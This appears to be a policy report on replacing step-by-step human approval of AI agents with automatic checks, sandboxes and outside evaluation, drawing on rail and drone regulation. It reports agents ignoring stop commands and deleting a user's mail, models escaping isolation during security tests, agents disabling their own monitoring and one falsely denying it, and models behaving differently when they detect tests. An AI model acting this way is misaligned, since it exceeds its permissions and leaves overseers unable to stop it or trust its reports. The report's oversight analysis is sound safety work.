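A train has an easier option, since it can stop. But passengers in a dark, silent carriage may eventually force the doors. The Office of Rail and Road wants an unauthorised door opening to bring the train to an emergency stop, alert controllers so that they can stop approaching trains, and cut off the electricity. These measures protect people walking on the track, but each may strand more trains. A controller who can still talk to the passengers on the first stranded train has the best chance of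 preventing this.

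## What a person does when supervising an AI agent

A company that wants to stop approving an AI agent's actions one by one needs a list of the supervisor's tasks, like the rail table of a driver's tasks. There are at least six, and the table below shows who does each one under three common ways of working.

| Task | Every action approved | A person watches and may interrupt | Unattended, reviewed afterwards |
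|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Person | Person, who can correct it during the work | Person, before the work starts |
| Allow actions | Person | System, within limits a person set | System, within limits a person set |
| Notice harm to outsiders | Person, before each action | Person, as it happens | System during the work, person at the review |
| Stop the agent | Person, by withholding approval | Person, by interrupting | System |
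| Undo damage | Person | Person | System during the work, person at the review |
| Answer for the result | Person | Person | Person |

"Person" means that a person is responsible for the task, even if software helps, as with "Staff" in the rail table. "System" covers the agent and any software that restricts or checks it. Outsiders are people who did not ask for the work, such as a colleague whose files the agent deletes or a customer who gets an email by mistake.

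When a person goes from approving an agent's actions to watching them, the system takes over only the task of allowing actions. The person still has to notice harm and stop the agent, and both become harder. An agent that needs approval does nothing while its supervisor is at lunch, but one that runs until interrupted carries on. The supervisor may have time to spot a problem and act halfway through a long job, but a command that overwrites a shared file can finish in less than a second.

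The supervisor also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by agents that use the AI company's models. Only 0.8 percent of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate came from an AI model that classified each action separately.

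A person remains responsible for the result throughout, but that responsibility can become harder to fulfill well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46 percent worried about being held responsible for such code or for code that no longer felt like theirs.

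### What the published scales leave out

Scales of automation go back to a ten-level one for controlling undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). For AI agents, that framework adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, named after the user's role:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
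2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the agent's logs and has an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable agent can work at a low level of autonomy. This distinction is useful for the same reason as the one between a train's equipment and how an operator runs it. But the levels don't specify who should notice harm to outsiders or undo damage. The name "approver" can also mislead, because an agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy on this scale, even though its user approves every action.

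Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares published scales, including one by Morris and colleagues whose levels describe the AI's role. In that scale the "consultant" is the AI, at level 2, but in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user, at level 3. Developers who tried a draft of the survey by Wu and colleagues found Feng's levels slow and hard to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

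Some newer scales cover more of the tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates how much autonomy an organisation is willing to answer for. At its third level, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other mitigation. An agent that waits for permission could therefore have the same rating as one that acts freely on files it can restore, although the second may have no person checking its actions.

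Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes the fullest scheme, for software security work. It has five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, and three human roles. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor sets limits and can halt the agent, and an accountable owner answers for the outcome at every level. Five criteria determine how much autonomy each action may have:

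- how serious a mistake would be;
- whether anyone can undo it;
- whether a decision is needed faster than a person could review it;
- whether something independent of the agent can check the result;
- whether an attacker could influence the action.

The criteria don't cover who would be harmed, so a change slightly risky for the company and one slightly risky for its customers could get the same level. The rules for assigning levels also overlap. Suppose an error in a change would be serious, but software can quickly reverse the change and independently check it, no attacker can influence it, and there is plenty of time for review. One rule lets the agent make the change within preset limits, while another requires a person's approval. A cautious company would presumably choose approval, but the scheme should specify which rule takes precedence.

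Most of these scales describe the person's role, not how well the person performs it. Feng and colleagues ask how designers could keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, but leave the question open. Ghanem would say that an operator who lacks the time or competence to judge a request provides no oversight.

### What approval steps achieve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. The automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.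 A reviewer's overall approval rate therefore matters less than the share of dangerous requests it refuses.

Anthropic tested whether people supervising an AI agent would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

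The testers had none of their own code at stake, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check works. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people who have clicked "approve" dozens of times. Adding a person after the automatic check would have helped little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

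People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

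Participants who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Yan's figures imply that participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60 percent, and the model 54 percent. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant had approved them. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show why the rule-writers were more lenient.

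The two studies are too different to compare directly, but it probably helped that Yan's participants had only 18 actions to consider, each described by its consequences. Coding agents usually show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A developer who approves a command to run a setup script may not know what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of them, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do.

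Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, a much higher rate than for its commands. A plan is easier to understand than a command, though users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

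Anthropic concludes that experienced users have replaced approval with active monitoring. It argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and that it matters more whether people can notice problems and intervene. Its advice to regulators seems right, but the interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users are watching for harm. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent).

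Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons for stepping in. Sixty-five percent did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In terms of the six tasks, most interruptions correct the goal, and far fewer protect outsiders.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In the survey, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent did so, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers working on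 safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

These are people's own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. Even so, a manager could not assume that staff on the most sensitive projects check requests most carefully.

### What developers put in place of approval

Many users had stopped approving actions before their company or the agent's maker made any decision about it. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. For most of them, the rule allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

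An employee who no longer checks an agent's requests is no longer a mitigation, just as a train driver who has stopped looking at the track is not. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that whether employees keep checking would vary from person to person. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between types of work explained about 2 percent.

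Until March, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and command. That month, Anthropic introduced an automatic replacement, auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the default on all subscription plans.

Auto mode sorts actions into three groups:

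1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review and reverse them later.
3. A separate AI model checks everything else, including most commands, and blocks what looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

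In Anthropic's early tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

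OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Trębacz and colleagues write that, of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, about 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and an automatic reviewer checked the other 720. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases, and a person had to step in for the other three. The reviewer OpenAI describes in its documentation does not check actions that the sandbox already allows, so the sandbox's limits have to be right because they are the only check on most of the agent's actions.

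The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly wanted more reliable agents before giving them more freedom, but 59 percent of their answers also asked for limits on what an agent can reach, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to reverse its mistakes. Only 20 percent of them logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, a person reviewing unattended work sees the finished code but may never learn if the agent read a file of passwords.

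### A coding agent moves from approved actions to unattended runs

Suppose an AI agent works in a software company's repository, which holds the company's code and the code's history. A developer approves each command. The managers now want the agent to work through the night, with developers reviewing the results in the morning. The hazards in this example are typical.

| Hazard | Old mitigation | Replacement | Evidence needed |
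|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or overwrites colleagues' work | Developer refuses the command | Agent works on its own copy and cannot change the shared version | Test attempts to change the shared version fail, and staff can restore lost work |
| An ordinary-looking script does damage | Developer reads the command | Software runs it in an isolated copy, checks the effects and discards them if harmful | Results on planted harmful scripts and on harmless ones with the same names |
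| The agent sends code or passwords outside | Developer checks the destination | Network access only to listed addresses, and no live passwords within reach | Test attempts to send fake passwords out fail |
| The agent misunderstands the task | Developer interrupts | Developer agrees a plan first, and the agent stops if the instructions are unclear | Trial runs with deliberately vague requests |
| Faulty code reaches customers | Developer follows the work and reviews the code | Automatic tests and review, then a developer's review before release | Share of planted faults that each check finds, alone and together |
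| The agent carries on after something goes wrong | Developer withholds approval | Limits on time and spending, and a stop control outside the agent | Timed stop tests, including at night |

The managers should first find out whether the old mitigations are still in place. If most developers have already let the agent run any Python program, it has been acting largely without approval for some time, and its record of few incidents is little evidence of how well approval works.

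*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why reading a command is not enough to approve a script. The same command to clear out old files and rebuild a program can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command uses. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy, gives a separate AI model a short report of the result, and undoes the changes if that model rejects the result. When the researchers hid destructive behaviour inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8 percent of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent with the existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the harmless versions of those tasks.

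Restoring the copy cannot bring back anything that has left it, so Caper's tests kept the network off. The company's agent will probably need some access, for example to download software components. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's compromise for its own staff, which allows expected addresses, blocks known bad ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. At night, requests for unfamiliar addresses would have to be refused, or the agent would have to wait until morning.

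Protecting outsiders from harm is the hardest task to hand over. If the agent emailed a customer's data to the wrong person at seven in the evening, the developer would find out at nine the next morning, if at all. The simplest solution is not to let the agent send email or release software overnight. A person would still approve those actions, and might read each request because there would be few of them.

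The company will probably want one AI model to check another's code, because 69 percent of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recommend automatic review for the same reason. But two models trained on similar material may overlook the same faults. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

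ratio = (share of changes with a fault that the checker misses) / (share of changes with a fault × checker's miss rate on faults from other sources)

Suppose 10 percent of the agent's changes contain a fault and the checker misses 20 percent of faults that came from elsewhere. If the agent and the checker failed independently, 2 percent of changes would get through with a fault. If 5 percent do, the ratio is 2.5, meaning the checker misses this agent's faults 2.5 times as often as it misses others. The company could then use a different model, or add conventional tests that don't depend on a model's judgment.

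The number of actions matters as well as the quality of the checks. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day with approval. If the company's developers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would miss about 0.86 dangerous actions a day. An automatic check that missed 11 percent would let through 0.11. But if the agent ran unattended and took 100,000 actions a day, the check would let through 1.1, more than the developers did. The automatic check loses its advantage once the agent takes about eight times as many actions, unless the other measures in the table keep the dangerous ones from doing harm.

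The managers may prefer to relax approval gradually as the agent shows that it is reliable, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises. They would need to count irreversible actions separately, because if 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, 10,000 actions without an accident include only about 80 of them. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is consistent with one irreversible action in 27 going wrong. Planted tests provide evidence faster. To show that a check misses no more than 1 percent of a certain kind of dangerous action, the company would need about 300 planted examples without a miss, and those examples would have to resemble what the agent really does.

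The company can install all the replacements while developers still approve every action, as RATP installed platform doors in Paris before it removed the drivers. But it shouldn't judge the new checks by whether they agree with the developers, who may be missing most of the dangerous commands. Someone with time to work out what the command would have done needs to review every disagreement.

Ghanem would then have the accountable owner decide whether the evidence is good enough. The owner should be independent of the team that runs the agent, much like the independent person who assesses new trains on a British metro. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. If the company later gave its overnight agent access to the customer database, the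 old tests would not show what the agent might do there, and the owner would have to decide again.

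## How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The software company's managers treated their overnight agent much as a metro treats the loss of its drivers. That approach is worth copying only if agents resemble trains and drones in the ways that make approvals work. The comparison rests on six premises:

1. An operator can list the person's tasks.
2. It can fence off the setting or measure it.
3. The system that runs is the one that somebody approved.
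4. The system's failures do not depend on whether anyone is watching.
5. Human performance gives a usable baseline.
6. An outside body can refuse.

Even if all six premises were false, a company that relied on a supervisor would still have reason to reconsider its approval when the supervisor leaves. The premises determine how much a fresh approval could prove. For example, if nobody can close off the setting an agent works in, the company should be slower to remove the supervisor.

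### Who has drawn on vehicles before

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable AI systems write safety cases, and they cite rail among the industries where a regulator must approve one before granting a licence. They argue that developers should carry the burden of proof because nobody yet knows which specific rules would make such systems safe, and developers know far more about the systems than regulators do. One of their rail sources is a British law from 2000, apparently the safety case regulations that Britain has since replaced, but their argument does not depend on it.

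*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other physical AI, describes EU rules that require pilots of autonomous drones to pass courses in theory and practical skills. Pilots of non-autonomous drones need less training but must keep the drone in sight. The paper finds that such rules fit autonomous systems poorly.

Most writers on AI agents compare them to cars rather than to trains or drones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts the car industry's six levels of driving automation. The European think tank interface draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which relieves the "user-in-charge" of criminal liability for harm the car does while driving itself.

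None of these works covers what happens to an approval when the person it relied on leaves. The comparison between removing a train's driver or a drone's observer and dropping the approval step for an AI agent is therefore this report's own, and critics have not yet examined it.

### Listing the supervisor's tasks

An agent's supervisor has about six tasks, which could be listed as the IEC's table does for railways and section 107.31 does for drone pilots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why such a list may not be enough. Conventional risk management assesses each new activity in advance and relies on a full account of what it covers, which nobody can give for an agent that does almost any office task. Many agents never get beyond experiments because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour that they cannot characterise. Companies usually respond by restricting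 the agent until it fits the old procedure.

The comparison needs a list of the supervisor's tasks, but this objection is about the agent's activities. A supervisor who approves refunds in the morning and software updates in the afternoon does the same six tasks both times.

A short list can still cover a lot of work that it doesn't spell out. "Notice harm to outsiders" is one entry, but an employee may do it by remembering that a customer is in a legal dispute with the company, which nobody has told the agent. University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* makes a similar criticism of the proposed drone rule, Part 108. It argues that a rule that provides only for supervisors overlooks the work of a person who adjusts a drone's pre-set grid flight over a wildfire on instructions from the crew below.

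Companies can find out what their supervisors contribute more easily than railways can find out what drivers contribute. Software can record every request a supervisor refuses, along with the reason, whereas much of what a driver does leaves no record. Several months of recorded refusals would show much of what supervisors contribute, but a company would have to start recording before it dropped the approval steps.

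*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests two ways around the listing problem. People could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or treat the agent like an apprentice and collect evidence of its fitness over time. Approving plans keeps a person involved at the start of each job, but helps only if the agent follows the plan. The apprentice model has a flaw, as the paper notes, because nobody can punish an AI or hold it to account. An apprentice's good record is also useful because the same apprentice comes back the next day, which may not be true of an agent.

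### Fencing off or measuring the setting

*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) cites the Docklands Light Railway as an autonomous system with a good safety record in a controlled setting, where barriers keep people off the track and signalling controls the traffic. It contrasts the railway with self-driving cars and with robots that work beside people in factories.

Drone operators can't fence off the sky, so they monitor it for other aircraft. According to the FAA, the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma obtained its first waiver to fly drones beyond sight without observers in January 2023. It used ground radar and a receiver for aircraft broadcasts, both shown on a single display.

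Fences and platform doors keep people away from a driverless train, and a sandbox similarly isolates an AI agent from other systems. But a sandbox must also withstand the agent's own attempts to get around it, which a train never makes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

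OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests to measure how dangerous they could be, so an agent that tidies a company's files is much less likely to do the same. Even so, the episode means that a company should consider a sandbox proven only after an agent at least as capable as the one that will work there has tried and failed to escape it, because a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold a newer one.

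Measuring an agent's surroundings is harder than counting aircraft. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a description of the conditions in which a system should work, and for AI it would cover the application and the users. The paper cites the FAA's approval of aircraft designs as a model and calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

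A company with three agents doing three jobs could manage that. A company that gives every employee a general assistant might need hundreds of assessments, and its employees would find new uses every week. It also lacks figures comparable to those for air traffic, such as how often an office agent meets an ambiguous instruction or a web page written to mislead it. It could collect these from its own logs, but until it does, the second premise holds mainly for agents with narrow jobs.

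### Approving a model that keeps changing

American Robotics could replace a damaged part of its drone only with an identical one. A company that uses an agent often does not own the underlying model, and the supplier may replace that model every few months. If the approval lapsed with each replacement, it might be out of date before the company had finished testing.

Replacing models also limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the supplier changes the model every 60 days. Each model then takes at most 600,000 actions, so by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect record cannot show that serious mistakes are rarer than one in 200,000 actions. If 0.8 percent of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a perfect record covers only 4,800 of them and can show only that fewer than one in 1,600 goes wrong. At 80 irreversible actions a day, that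 limit still allows about one serious mistake every 20 days.

Milburn and Erskine (2019) expected AI on trains to be proven through a record of repeated tests in extreme conditions, followed by service with a driver still present. This works for a train whose software rarely changes. If an AI agent gets a new model every two months, the record has to start again each time unless someone can show why the old one still applies.

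Repeating old tests on a new system can preserve some of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards for one of its agent models by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model unnecessarily started a second agent session with approval checks turned off. A company whose safety argument depends on those checks might judge that more severe. Replays also test only for known mistakes, and a new model may make different ones.

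Buhl and colleagues suggest another solution, writing the expected change into the safety case. Their sketch allows for one year of improvement in the tools and prompts around a model, and for some additional training. If developments exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. The allowance works like the expiry date on a waiver, except that it depends on progress instead of the calendar. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If improvement in the tools sped up as much, an allowance planned for a year would last about six months.

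Developers doubt that they can match aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. A company that only uses agents has the simpler option of keeping the old model running until the new one has passed the same tests, if the supplier allows it.

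### Behaviour under observation

Testing a train or a drone is useful because the machine does not detect that it is being tested. The cable in the Yokohama train, for example, wore through at the same rate whether or not an inspector was on board.

Agents are less straightforward. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents weakened their monitoring systems while working on internal coding tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents took routine instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not consider the incidents among its most severe.

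The incidents show that a safeguard within the agent's reach is not independent of the agent, whatever the agent's reasons, but they do not show that agents behave worse when nobody is watching. The false denial resembles what happened in Yokohama, where the train's own report of its direction was also wrong. In both cases the people in charge needed a measurement that did not come from the machine.

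There is also more direct evidence that observation matters. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. The effect on test results can be large. Suppose an agent recognises a share *d* of the planted tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests reveal anything, so the limit after *n* tests without a failure is

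failure rate ≤ 3 / ((1 − *d*) × *n*)

If the agent recognises none of the tests as tests, 300 tests without a failure show that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. If it recognises 90 percent of them, only 30 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 10 percent. The company would then need 3,000 tests without a failure to get back to 1 percent, and it may not know *d*, the share of tests the agent recognises.

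Regulators have already encountered machines that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for agents is to replay real work or audit it afterwards, because an agent is less likely to take a task for a test if someone actually needed it done.

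Some evidence does not depend on the agent's behaviour. A network that blocks unlisted addresses does so whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. The fourth premise therefore fails for evidence about an agent's good conduct but largely holds for evidence about limits outside its control, provided that it cannot change them. An approval for unattended work should rest mostly on evidence about those limits.

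### Comparing the agent with a person

Under British guidance, an unattended railway should be at least as good as one with drivers, and the FAA calculates how far away an observer can protect a drone. Both comparisons rely on the driver or observer doing the job reasonably well. The people who supervised an agent in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven, so a replacement could easily do better than they did and still be unsafe.

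The company also has to decide whom to compare the agent with, such as the supervisor or the employee who previously did the work. Suppose that employee sent 50 customer emails a day and misdirected one in 1,000, or one every 20 working days. The agent misdirects only one in 5,000 but sends 2,000 a day, so it makes eight mistakes in the same period and does eight times as much damage despite its lower error rate. Metros rarely have this problem, because removing the drivers does not multiply the number of trains by 40.

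A company can avoid the problem by comparing total harm, or by asking whether the work is safe enough regardless of how people did it, as the FAA does for waivers. Buhl and colleagues use the second approach for catastrophic risks. Their illustrative safety case treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million per year. No operating record could show that a risk is below that limit, since the 3/*n* rule would require 30 million years without such an event.

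Their sketch instead uses an "inability argument", that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A railway could make the same argument for a train too slow to injure anyone. The argument stops working once a system can cause serious harm, and models keep becoming more capable. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's model Astra had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattack skills. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

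The human baseline is still useful for common mistakes that leave a record, such as misdirected emails and broken software. It is not much help for rare disasters, and neither are the railways' own accident statistics.

### Whether anyone outside can refuse

In April 2025, Washington's rail safety commission refused to let Metro extend automatic driving, which delayed the extension. The FAA refuses or drops most applications to fly drones beyond sight. According to trade association figures in Inside Unmanned Systems, it approved about 9 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024.

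Nobody has comparable power over a company that wants to stop approving its agent's actions. The nearest developments concern the companies that build the models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access, starting with METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

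OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

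Critics thought the assessors' access fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the access was very narrow and that the assessors could not see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

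Even with wider access, the evaluators could not refuse anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff have social ties to the industry that would disqualify an accountant. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier assessment of four developers in which each company could withdraw at any point.

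Publication has some force. The NTSB cannot order an airline to change anything either, and its reports still matter. But the NTSB has a legal right to access a crash site, and an airline cannot end an investigation that is going badly. Gyges is right about this difference in authority. However, calling the arrangement close to an attempt to evade oversight goes beyond the evidence, because Anthropic has given up the power to suppress METR's findings.

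Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers do not make a developer wait for permission, whereas a British metro must wait for its amended certificate. Some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research puts the testing of unreleased models out of the Commission's reach, according to an October article in The Next Web.

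Other laws mostly require developers to produce documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. Some people want the law to require more. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that developers should need approval before they proceed, partly because approval regimes force companies to share what they know. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.

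All of this applies to the model, so it is like approving a drone's design. Letting the drone fly without observers over a particular field is a separate decision, and for agents the user makes that decision alone. There is a gap even in banking, whose supervisors Amodei used as his comparison. US regulators replaced their guidance on banks' models in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, according to *The Diligence Wall*.

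An outside regulator for every office agent would be absurd, and even British metros may use their own independent assessor for new trains. The sixth premise can therefore still hold in a weaker form, in which someone can refuse a change and the managers who want it cannot overrule them. A company can set this up itself, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

### The case against asking again

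Approval processes cause harm when they delay something useful. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes how drones helped responders survey areas hit by floods and landslides, while the rule requiring pilots to keep drones in sight limited the flights that could have helped most, such as carrying supplies to cut-off communities. Each month spent waiting to approve an unattended AI agent would also harm people if the agent would make fewer mistakes than the staff whose work it takes over.

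Suppose the agent has a 90 percent chance of preventing two serious mistakes a month, and a 10 percent chance of causing 30 before the company notices and stops it. If approval takes six months, waiting would on average allow 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 mistakes that the agent would have prevented, and avoid 0.1 × 30 = 3 that it would have caused. The company should go ahead without waiting. The answer changes if the agent could do something the company cannot stop or undo, such as publishing customers' medical records.

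Another objection is that the evidence is expensive to produce. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the expense of managing risks properly, which a careful developer already pays for, from the expense of documenting that work, which templates can reduce. Both expenses would be harder for a small business with one agent to bear than for OpenAI.

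For many tasks, requiring approval would achieve nothing. If an agent sorts a copy of a photo library, any harm it does can be fixed by deleting the copy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* warns that a single standard for all agents creates needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. Too many approvals would also teach people to click through them, which is how the original approval steps failed.

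### Proof scaled to risk

The FAA answers the same complaint by demanding more proof for riskier flights. Part 108 would continue this with its permits and certificates. According to Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*, permit holders' staff would need only basic training, while certificate holders would need a full training program and a safety management system that the FAA could audit.

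*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise matches human oversight to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. It lets people review actions in batches, and when one agent delegates to others, it makes whoever runs the coordinating system responsible for overseeing the whole chain. Companies that want to drop approval steps might adapt this approach as follows.

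| What the agent can reach | Who decides | Evidence before approval steps go |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy of the files, with no network | The team's manager | A successful test of restoring the files |
| Shared company systems with backups | Someone independent of the team | Planted tests, monitoring the agent cannot change, timed stop tests |
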